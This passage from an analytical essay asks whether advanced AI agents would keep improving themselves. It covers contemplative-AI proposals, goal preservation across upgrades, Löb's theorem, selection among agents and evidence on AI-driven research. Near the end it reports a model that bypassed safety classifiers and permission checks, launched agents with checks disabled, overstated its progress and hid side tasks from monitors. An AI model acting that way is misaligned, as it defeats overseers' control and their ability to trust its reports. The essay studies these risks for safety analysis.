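Cegłowski's roommate is also a poor model of an agent that has settled, because he presumably had some use for a faster computer. Cegłowski jokes that his idle AI might still use superhuman persuasion to get people to bring it brownies, and such an AI would want to stay persuasive.

### Could developers build a contemplative mind?

If intelligence doesn't lead to contemplation by itself, designers might still put it there. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building AI on four principles drawn mainly from Buddhism:

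- Mindfulness means that the system continually watches its own processes, so that it notices when a narrow goal has taken over.
- Emptiness means that it treats its beliefs, goals and values as approximate and open to revision.
- Non-duality means that it doesn't treat the boundary between itself and others as fundamental.
- Boundless care means that it tries to reduce the suffering of all beings.

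This is a claim about what developers could and should do, not a prediction of what advanced minds will become. Laukkonen and colleagues fear that rules imposed from outside will fail once a system is more intelligent than the people enforcing them, so they want its understanding of the world to support good behaviour instead. They suggest building the principles into the system's architecture, including them in a written document that guides its training, or rewarding reasoning that follows them.

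They express emptiness in the mathematics of active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. A simplified version of their formula is

F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o | s) p(s)^α ) ] ds

Here s is a possible state of the world, o is what the system observes, p(s) is its prior belief and q(s) is its belief after the observation. The system chooses q to minimize F, which makes q(s) proportional to p(o | s) × p(s)^α. The exponent α sets how much the prior counts. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner has an α of 1, and a system with a lower α relies less on its prior.

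Suppose a system is 99% sure that people still want it to finish a task. It then observes behaviour that is 20 times as likely if they don't.

| α | Prior odds that people want it to finish | Odds after the observation | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 9.95 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 33% |

The first system would probably carry on, while the second would probably stop and ask. Active inference represents goals as a kind of prior too, so a low α could also weaken the system's commitment to its goals. An agent that expects to revise its goals has less reason to spend years preparing to pursue its present ones. Emptiness might therefore weaken the motive for long-term self-improvement.

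But the same setting could also weaken the system's commitment to boundless care. If every value is provisional, compassion is too, and a manipulator would need less evidence to argue the system out of it. Laukkonen and colleagues want the system to question even the principle of emptiness, and they rely on care to keep its changing norms directed at reducing harm. That requires care to be more stable than the other values, but nothing in the formula makes it so. A designer could give different priors different weights, but that would fix a value in place after all.

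The proposal also generalises from human meditators, who have bodies and start with human emotions that practice can redirect. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that a machine might not understand contemplative insights without consciousness, though they think a functional equivalent could be enough. They also acknowledge that the science of contemplation is arguably in its infancy, that some people misuse contemplative insights, and that a mind could grasp emptiness without becoming compassionate. Most of the available tests add contemplative prompts to existing models, so they provide little evidence about a mind built to be contemplative from the start. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), for example, tested eight existing models this way in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*.

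Such a mind would not necessarily be restful. Laukkonen and colleagues want it to become better at relieving suffering as its capabilities grow. They draw on a proposal by Doctor and others that care drives intelligence, because an agent that tries to address a wider range of suffering has to understand more of the world. An agent that cared about every being that could suffer would have one of the least bounded goals proposed, and good reason to improve itself. Its compassion might lead it to refuse some improvements, such as hardware whose construction would harm people.

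### Would a contemplative agent be quiet?

Aristotle thinks a contemplative life takes few resources. A philosopher needs food and health, but one can act nobly without "ruling earth and sea", and possessions can get in the way of contemplation. A contemplative superintelligence might likewise want few resources.

Bostrom considers a similar assumption unwarranted, namely that a superintelligence without rivals would want only enough computers to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. More computers would let the agent run faster and for longer, or create additional minds. The assumption is tempting because people accumulate much of what they own for status, mates and influence, which wouldn't matter to an agent with no society to compete in.

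Whether a contemplative agent would want to improve itself depends on what it counts as success. An agent that calculates digits of pi can always use more hardware, while one that is content just to think has no use for it. But if the second agent measured success by its number of thoughts, it would still want faster software for the hardware it already had. It would be indifferent to faster software too only if it measured success by the time it spent thinking.

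Suppose four agents would each last 100 years if they did nothing but think or calculate. Each can take one year off to build a second computer, write software that doubles its speed, or build defences that extend its total life to 1,000 years. The table gives the value of each choice, with one year of work at the original speed counting as 1.

| What the agent counts | Do nothing | Second computer | Faster software | Defences |
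|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 100 | 198 | 198 | 999 |
| Thoughts on its original hardware | 100 | 99 | 198 | 999 |
| Years spent thinking (the content thinker) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 999 |
| Share of its life spent thinking | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

The pi calculator would accept all three projects. The content thinker would refuse the computer and the software but build the defences, for the same reason that the 32-paperclip agent guards its clips. It could do this without enlarging its own mind, by building a separate guardian that studies possible threats, acquires resources and improves itself. The system around the thinker might therefore keep growing, even though the thinker itself would be as quiet as its designers intended.

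Only the agent in the last row refuses everything. It already spends its whole life thinking, so any other activity lowers its score. A long life is no better than a short one, so it would not resist being switched off. This goal is strange but coherent, and a superintelligent agent could have it, so a contemplative superintelligence could settle completely, without even seeking security. It is hard to see why anyone would build one, though, since it would do no work for its owners.

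Aristotle distinguishes "those who know" from "those who inquire", and expects the knowers to pass their time more pleasantly. An agent that wanted to dwell on a truth it already understood would need only enough capacity to keep that truth in mind. An inquirer wants truths it doesn't yet have, and some may be beyond its present abilities, because a proof might be too long for its memory or depend on a concept it can't form. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is an inquirer of this kind. Most of the human thinkers we admire for contemplation were also inquirers, though people often picture contemplation as dwelling quietly on what one already knows.

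### When improving the mind counts as thinking

When a paperclip maximiser spends time upgrading itself, it loses time it could have spent making paperclips. A contemplative agent may lose much less, because working out how its mind could be better is itself a form of thinking. If it values that thinking as much as any other, it loses nothing by continuing to look for improvements.

The earlier example of an agent with 100 days shows how much this matters. Each upgrade takes four days, and the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Now let the agent value thinking, with the upgrades raising the value of each day's thought, and let f be the fraction of the upgrading time that counts as worthwhile thinking. If T days remain, an upgrade that raises the value of a day's thought by a fraction g is worth making when

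g > 4(1 − f) / (T − 4)

If f is 0, the formula is the same as for the paperclip maximiser, and the agent stops after four upgrades. If f is one half, it makes a fifth, because it needs a gain of only 2.5% and the fifth upgrade offers 3.1%. If f is 1, any gain is enough, so the agent keeps upgrading for as long as it has time to benefit. It makes 24 upgrades, which take 96 of its 100 days, although the later ones add almost nothing.

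The last agent is contemplative, yet it improves itself for nearly its whole life. With no deadline and an endless supply of improvements, it could do so forever. Unlike the paperclip maximiser that never started making clips, it would be getting what it wanted all along. So an agent can be contemplative and still keep improving itself indefinitely, and a love of thought could make it improve itself more than a practical goal would.

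This depends on what the agent regards as thinking. Aristotle separates contemplation from production, so he would presumably not count making new chips as thinking. An agent that agreed with him might enjoy studying its own design but dislike manufacturing the hardware. It could delegate the manufacturing to other machines, but would then have to decide how far to trust them.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a military supercomputer loses interest in strategy, takes up philosophy and eventually stops speaking to people. If a real machine did the same, engineers would have to work out why. It might have settled into contemplation or broken down, or it might be rebuilding its mind and have nothing more to gain from talking to them. Its use of hardware and electricity would be better evidence than its silence, but could still mislead them, because a machine that improved only its software might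 not need more of either.

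## Would the agent trust the version it would become?

An agent that rebuilds its own mind has to trust the mind it will have afterwards, just as it has to trust any machines it delegates work to. The calculations for the paperclip maximiser assumed that it would still want paperclips after each upgrade. If an upgrade changed that goal, the extra capability would go towards something other than making paperclips.

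Bostrom calls an agent's interest in keeping its present final goals "goal-content integrity". He considers it more basic than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself or move between computers has little reason to preserve any particular machine, but it needs some agent to keep pursuing its goal. A paperclip maximiser would therefore accept deletion if its replacement would make more paperclips.

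People seem less careful about this. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake, though they may not like children now. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way.

Salib's paper gives a detailed argument for Chalmers's 2010 suggestion that a capable AI might see a successor as against its interests.

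### An alignment problem for AIs

Alignment means giving an AI the goals that its creator wants it to have. Salib takes the usual argument that people should fear very capable AI and applies it to an AI that is thinking about improving itself:

1. Almost any goal can go with any level of capability, so a more capable successor won't automatically share the agent's goals.
2. Whatever the successor wants, it will have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, possibly at the agent's expense.
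3. Aligning a more capable system is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An agent that understands all this will avoid creating a more capable successor until it knows how to align one.

The third step needs the most defence, because an AI seems to have an advantage over people. It could copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, into its successor. Salib replies that the formula might count only the paperclips that the AI itself makes. A successor with its own copy would want to make all the paperclips itself, and would compete with the original for steel.

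The agent and its successor could instead share a single formula that rewarded both for the same paperclips. But Salib argues that the original may not care about the formula, because training often produces goals that only correlate with what the formula rewards. For example, natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, but it produced people who wanted food and sex, and they still want these things now that they know about evolution. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would regard this as a disaster because the successor did no bending.

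Salib gives three reasons to expect such mismatches. First, many different goals earn a high score in training, so a system is likely to find one of the others first. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan with than abstract ones. For example, it is easier to plan a morning around getting food than around having many descendants. Third, developers discard systems that visibly try to manipulate the score.

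An AI could read its objective function, but its learned goals would be spread across billions of parameters. To pass those goals on reliably to its next version, it would have to work out how its own network represents them, which human researchers can't yet do for the systems they build.

This part of the argument depends on how developers build the AI, as Salib acknowledges. An agent whose goal was written in readable code could copy the goal exactly. Even then, an upgrade might change how the agent represents the world, and Bostrom notes that the agent would have to translate its goal into the new terms. If its code defined a paperclip as a solid object of a certain shape, and its new mind described the world only as particles, it would have to decide which arrangements of particles counted as paperclips.

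### How much trust does an upgrade need?

An agent can have good reason to upgrade itself without being certain that its successor will share its goal. Suppose the agent can achieve 1 unit of what it values with its present mind. A successor would achieve 3 units if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. If p is the chance that it shares the goal, the upgrade has an expected value of 3p, so the agent should go ahead only if p is greater than one in three.

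For an upgrade that raises output by a fraction g, the condition is

p > 1 / (1 + g)

An upgrade that adds 1% requires the agent to be more than 99% confident in its successor, and the required confidence rises as the gains shrink.

The table applies this to the paperclip maximiser, which has 100 days to work and needs four days for each upgrade. The last column includes the clips it loses during those four days.

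| Upgrade | Gain in output | Trust needed if the upgrade took no time | Trust needed if it takes four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Second | 25% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Third | 12.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Fifth | 3.1% | 97.0% | Not worthwhile at any level |

If the agent is certain that its goal will survive each upgrade, it makes four. If it is 95% sure each time, it makes three, and if it is 90% sure, it makes two.

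Distrust has much less effect when the gains stay large. If every upgrade adds 50% and has a 90% chance of preserving the goal, each one multiplies the expected output by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The agent then makes 22 upgrades, only one fewer than the most it would consider with complete trust. There is only about a 10% chance that it still wants paperclips after those upgrades, but if it does, it would make so many that upgrading 22 times has the highest expected total.

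The thresholds also depend on what a successor with different goals would do. If it destroyed as many paperclips as the original would have made, the upgrade that triples output would need a chance of more than one in two of preserving the original's goals, instead of one in three. If it still made half as many as the original, a chance of more than one in five would be enough. Salib's successor that casts paperclips is a disaster only because the original cares about nothing but bending. The successor of an agent with several goals might still serve most of them.

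### Can the agent prove that its successor is safe?

An agent could avoid the gamble if it could prove that its successor would serve its goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward version runs into a problem in mathematical logic, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

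Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action will serve its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but searches for proofs much faster. The agent might reason like this:

1. My successor will act only if it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. If everything it proves is true, then everything it does will serve the goal.
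3. So I can approve it if I can prove that everything it proves is true.

The agent can't complete the last step. Its successor uses the same axioms, so the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system that can reason about its own proofs in the usual way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement. So it can show that its proofs of a statement would be right only when it can already prove that statement.

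The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be any statement, and suppose the system can prove "if the system can prove S, then S is true". We can construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then S is true".

1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that L is provable. Putting these together, it can prove S.
2. The system trusts its proofs of S. So if it can prove L, then S is true.
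3. That is exactly what L states, so the system has just proved L.
4. From steps 2 and 3, it follows that S is true, so the system has proved S.

S could be "0 = 1", so a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove something false.

The agent could still approve particular actions after proving that they would work. But a more intelligent successor is useful largely because it will think of plans that the original can't. The agent could also approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last, even though it might think faster.

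### Ways around the obstacle

One response is to limit what the successor can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that it only helps the original agent prove theorems. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine could then improve its search for proofs while leaving its decisions to the part it already trusts.

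Others have changed the logic used to model agents. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that become inconsistent when agents can reflect on their own reasoning. The paper presents two logics that avoid this inconsistency and still give a reasonable account of knowledge and belief.

The agent could also stop demanding proof. In 2013, Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some probabilistic agents would trust themselves. It defines trust as having no preference for modifying another agent, or one's own later self, when given the chance. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which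 recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If the agent affects the outcome only through its behaviour, it never gains by modifying itself, because it can plan to do whatever the modified version would do. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since the agent never has to rely on a later decision it can't predict.

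In a more realistic version, the agent decides what to do in one situation at a time, and knows how it will make its later decisions but not what they will be. The paper proves that this agent also has no reason to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that each modification can change the response to just one situation, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose. The paper compares the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

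These theorems give conditions under which an agent wouldn't change how it makes decisions. They don't show that it would trust a more intelligent successor, because the agents in them already find the best action without effort and couldn't gain by thinking better. Demski and colleagues identify reasoning with limited computing power as a central open problem.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design for self-improving systems that requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that the formal obstacles limit self-improvement without ruling it out. This seems right. The Löbian obstacle would stop an agent that insisted on proof, but few useful agents could insist on proof for everything they did. An agent willing to act on a high probability can still improve itself if that probability is above the threshold for the upgrade.

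### Can it test the successor instead?

An agent could estimate that probability by testing each proposed upgrade before adopting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an automatic test must handle any possible program and always reach a verdict, it cannot accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

Their proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Randomized tests fail too, because each has a more than one in three chance of error on some program. Nor can any search procedure always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one and never return a proposal that isn't an improvement.

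The theorem allows for a cautious agent that rejects any upgrade it can't verify. Such an agent would never accept a bad upgrade, but it would miss some good ones and might stop improving while useful upgrades remained. The program in the proof is artificial, but a successor with its own goals could have a similar incentive to behave well until the agent accepted it.

Moser and colleagues show that a reliable search is possible if each test has a fixed length and the number of proposals is known and finite. However, the search is reliable only about what the test measures. They construct a series of upgrades in which each version scores better on the test than the one before but is actually worse.

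Suppose the paperclip maximiser tests every upgrade for 100 days. Each one adds 10 clips during the test and loses 50 later. After ten upgrades, the test score has risen by 100 clips, but the agent will make 400 fewer in total. A longer test would catch this loss but could still miss one that appeared later, and the agent would have to wait longer to use each upgrade.

### Hardware, copies and small steps

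Many improvements seem unlikely to change an agent's goals. Commenters on the shorter version of the paper that Salib posted online gave faster processors, more memory, better models of the world and narrow AI tools as examples. One said that if he were a mind running on silicon, he would happily accept better hardware but would hesitate to change his core algorithms. He might start with additions like a calculator or a search engine, and the gains could help him prove that deeper changes were safe.

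Salib concedes that better hardware is a relatively low-risk form of self-improvement, but he doubts that it is completely safe, because a large change in speed can affect what a mind cares about. An emulated human brain that ran much faster than normal would find the physical world unbearably slow and might develop very different priorities. An AI might also need to build a chip factory, which would give people a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

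Salib suggests that by self-improvement he means changes that could plausibly alter the system's goals in ways it didn't plan. This definition makes his claim easier to defend but much less useful as a forecast, because an agent could refuse every such change and still become far more capable through hardware, data and tools. He expects these safer methods to produce less dramatic gains, but that is a prediction about technology that his argument about incentives doesn't establish.

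An agent could also make exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. But if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy is a competitor. Salib adds that large groups often act in ways none of their members intend, as corporations and governments do. One commenter proposed deleting each copy after a short time or at the end of its task, and forbidding copies of copies. The copies' goals would then have little time to drift apart, and the agent could use the copies to work on a more permanent solution to alignment.

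Another commenter proposed making small changes, checking the results and restoring a backup if something went wrong. Salib answers that a version whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't restore the backup. That is a good objection if the new version controls the backup, but a weaker one if the original keeps running separately and can switch the new version off. Switching it off is easier when the new version is only slightly more capable.

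The risks of small steps can add up. Seventy upgrades of 1% double an agent's output. If each one has a 99% chance of preserving its goal, the chance that the goal survives all seventy is 49%. Counting only output that serves the original goal, the agent would do slightly better not to start. At 99.5% per step, the goal has a 70% chance of surviving, and the expected output rises by 41%. Smaller steps therefore help only if they reduce the risk by more than they reduce the gain. Some risks may also appear too late for any check to catch. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

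### Which ability comes first?

An agent that could reliably align its successors would not have this reason to hold back. Salib therefore expects an agent's behaviour to depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. The six possible orders lead to three patterns of behaviour.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
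|---|---|
| It can improve itself, then recognises the risk, then can align a successor | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| It recognises the risk before it has either of the other abilities | Doesn't improve itself until it has all three |
| It can align a successor before it recognises the risk | Improves itself without pausing as soon as it can |

Salib thinks AIs will be able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then improve themselves, then solve alignment. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That understanding is enough to recognise the risk, but self-improvement also requires advanced knowledge of machine learning. Building a capable AI that shares one's goals is even harder than building just any capable AI. Human abilities follow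 the same order, since most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment.

He predicts that once AIs reach roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs might not pause, but he thinks people would then probably solve alignment soon too.

AI's progress since 2024 doesn't refute Salib's prediction, because people still decide that systems should improve. But the prediction depends on more than the order in which the abilities emerge, since an agent that can recognise a risk may still find it worth taking. An AI of roughly human ability might have an enormous amount to gain. If a successor would achieve 100 times as much, the agent should go ahead when there is more than a 1% chance that the successor will share its goal. For the same level of trust,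 the case for pausing is stronger later, when the remaining gains are small. Salib's argument may therefore give a superintelligence more reason to stop than it gives the human-level systems he had in mind.

A superintelligence would also be better at alignment, and might have become superintelligent by aligning a long series of successors. But each successor would be more capable than the last and could be harder to check. Whether the agent stopped would depend on whether it got better at predicting its successors faster than the gains from creating them declined.

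### Agents that would go ahead anyway

Some agents would not consider the danger. Salib warns that people might build a narrow system that excels at AI research but doesn't understand itself or its goals, just as a chess engine can play superbly without knowing that it is one. He considers such a system extremely dangerous, though he doesn't count its work as self-improvement because people would be directing it.

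Other agents might understand the danger and not care. If an agent's final goal was for more intelligent minds to exist, a successor that wanted something else would still satisfy it. An impatient agent could also accept a successor whose goals would change later. If it discounts the future by 1% a day, then in a future in which every day is equally good, everything after the first three years makes up less than one fifty-thousandth of the total value it sees. It would readily give up its influence after those three years for a slightly better first year.

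A patient agent with no rivals has more reason to be careful. Bostrom suggests that such a superintelligence might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability if it wasn't certain it could withstand them. It could postpone a doubtful upgrade for a century to study the risks, and the delay would matter little if it expected to last for millions of years.

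## Would rivals and developers let an agent stop?

An agent that postpones a doubtful upgrade for a century has to be confident that nobody will overtake it in the meantime. If others keep improving, they may take the resources it depends on, even if it had good reason to wait. If people own the agent, they could also replace it with a more capable system. So the agent's own wishes may not decide whether it can settle, or whether AI as a whole stops improving.

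### Selection among agents

Suppose 100 agents split a fixed supply of 100 units of resources equally. Ninety-nine have settled. The other is a seeker, meaning it keeps gaining capability, and it uses its gains to double its holding relative to each settled agent's every period. After n periods, its share of the supply is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99).

| Periods | Seeker's share | Units left for each of the others |
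|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 14 | 99.4% | 0.006 |

A content thinker that needed half a unit to run its mind would have too little by the seventh period. A much smaller advantage has the same effect if it lasts. A seeker that gained only 1% on the others each period would hold more than half of the total after 462 periods.

This process needs the same conditions as natural selection. The first is variation, because if every agent settles, there is none left to displace the settled ones. One seeker provides enough variation, and if each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of being a seeker, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

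The second is inheritance. A seeker's successors have to be seekers too, but some might settle, for example because an upgrade changed their goals. If a tenth of the seekers' resources went to successors that settled after each doubling, the seekers' share would level off at 80%. If half did, the seekers would never get ahead. Difficulty in passing on goals therefore limits selection as well as self-improvement.

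The third condition is that resources are scarce. If the seeker took its extra resources from uninhabited space, the other agents could still have one unit each after ten periods, although their combined share would have fallen below 9%. An agent that wanted only to think would lose nothing unless the seeker later used its lead against it.

Steady doubling is also unlikely to last. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers had slowed as the company got larger, and that the same was true of Intel. Bostrom notes that over cosmic distances, the speed of light would limit an agent's resources to polynomial growth, which is eventually much slower than doubling. And if all the agents reached the same ceiling on capability, the seeker would gain no further advantage from seeking.

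An agent that spent everything on upgrades and never used them to gain resources would lose to one that upgraded less. Selection would therefore probably favour agents that improve themselves for as long as it helps them compete, which might be a very long time but needn't be forever.

Intelligent agents could also anticipate this. The 32-paperclip agent would have a reason to gain capability before a rival tried to take its paperclips, so competition could turn some settled agents into seekers without displacing any agent. The agent that cares only about the share of its life it spends thinking would do nothing to save itself, so competition is most likely to remove the agents that settle most completely.

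### Improvement without an agent that wants it

Even if no AI wanted to improve, developers could keep improving AI. The engineer Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can automate more and more tasks, including those that make up AI research and development.
2. Automating these tasks speeds up the development of better AI, which can automate more of them.
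3. The work can be divided among many specialised systems, each with a bounded task. Improving one of these systems is itself a bounded task.
4. AI technology as a whole can therefore improve itself recursively, even if no system in it modifies itself or wants to.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Agents are one product these services could provide, and progress doesn't depend on agents. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, in a world that probably already has superintelligent capabilities without them.

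Naam describes such a loop at Intel, which uses computers to design its chips. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations, which help its engineers design the next generation. This doesn't require the chips to have goals. Naam argues that loops like this also meet resistance, and Vinding adds that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. These are reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive, but they don't make growth depend on what any AI wants.

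If Drexler is right, an AI that lost interest in its work would do little to slow progress. The firm that owned it would presumably retrain it or use another system, as it would with any tool that stopped working. Competition gives firms a strong incentive to do this, and *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research.

But a firm needs its systems to work, whether or not they want to become more capable. It would have no use for a contemplative system that refused every task, but it might keep one that did excellent research and had no interest in improving its own mind, at least until the firm had built something better. Commercial pressure therefore removes idle systems more reliably than contented ones that work. It might also accidentally create systems that seek improvement, since a system that developers reward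 for improving AI could come to value the improvement itself, much as the agent trained to open chests came to value keys.

All this assumes that people can still replace their systems, and a superintelligent agent that controlled its own hardware might not let them. Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, but he acknowledges that advanced AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

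### How much AI research do AI systems do?

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. According to *The State of AI*, 130 of the company's research staff were polled, and their median estimate was that they produce about four times as much with AI as without it.

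In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the main results:

- Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.
- Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.
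- Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The figures therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own role, though the rise since February is probably too large to come from rating errors alone.

AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of research. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and kept trying actions that weren't working.

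METR tested the same model before its release. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model faster, where feedback is plentiful and success is easy to measure, but it fell short of experts in open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR's higher estimate, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, came from a later 11-week study inside the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate covers well-defined tasks and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate of the actual pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to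 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this. The two estimates may also differ partly because of timing, since Anthropic had warned that its indicators would be slow to show a recent acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

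METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. An estimate that starts at 1.1 is a weak basis for a date that precise, but it is much better evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, at least on tasks with clear answers.

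### Improving on instruction and seeking to improve

All these figures measure work that people asked for. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem, so people need to supply only the goal. The State of AI says the company still finds Claude lacking at choosing goals. Even if Claude's share of the research rose from 26% to 100%, that would not show that Claude wanted to do any of it.

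Evidence that an agent seeks improvement could include upgrading itself when nobody had asked, taking computing power from its assigned work to do so, or continuing after people told it to stop. What models do without an assigned task is also more direct evidence of whether they seek improvement than their research output is.

Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 overstepping its permissions while monitoring it. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it launched other agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own.

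That is limited evidence against a hidden drive to self-improvement. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had examined at completing secret side tasks undetected. People also see very little of what the models do. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 of the company's agent transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of those reach human reviewers.

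### Could rivals agree to stop?

A developer that stops alone risks falling behind, and the faster research moves, the more it loses. If the pace of research doubles, a six-month pause gives up as much progress as a year-long pause did before. This makes an agreement with rivals to stop more attractive than stopping alone. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which is weaker than a promise to stop.

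Superintelligent agents might face the same problem. Suppose two of them each get 10 units of what they value if both stop improving, and 6 if both continue. If only one stops, it gets 2 and the other gets 12. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both continue and each gets 6 rather than 10.

Now suppose they agree to stop, and each will start again if it catches the other cheating. Cheating is worth 12 if the other agent doesn't notice and 6 if it does. If q is the chance that it notices, cheating has an expected value of 12 − 6q. When q is greater than one in three, that is less than the 10 an agent gets by keeping the agreement. The agents can therefore keep the agreement without trusting each other's motives, as long as they are fairly good at detecting violations.

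AIs might find it easier than people do to agree to limits on self-improvement, because they could make their promises credible by visibly rewriting their own goals. But an agent may be able to improve its software without leaving much for others to see, whereas a new chip factory is hard to hide, so an agreement might limit hardware more effectively than software. It would also be harder to maintain among a hundred agents than between two, because a single successful cheat could restart selection for agents that keep improving.

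### Agents without rivals

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a superintelligent agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition. Nobody can displace it, so it is under no selection pressure to keep improving. By Bostrom's reasoning, it might leave a technology undeveloped because it has no use for the technology, discounts the future too heavily, has a final value or commitment that rules the technology out, or doubts its own stability.

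Bostrom illustrates the last reason with a world government, which might avoid developing technologies that would help rebels, even if they had good uses. It might also avoid weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, because they could cause havoc if the government fell. A superintelligence made up of many cooperating copies might similarly worry about upgrading them, because more capable copies might also be more capable rebels. Bostrom adds that some of the usual reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

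An agent with no rivals has one fewer reason to improve itself, but its goals may still give it others. A paperclip maximiser alone in the universe would still want better factories, and Bostrom expects such an agent to keep collecting matter until the accelerating expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. The absence of rivals matters most for agents whose own goals would let them settle.

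An agent might also settle safely while weaker rivals remained. Suppose it has 90 of the world's 100 units of resources, and an attacker needs at least half as much as the defender to have a chance of winning. Its rivals would need 45 units but have only 10 between them. The agent could stop improving and stay safe as long as those figures didn't change.

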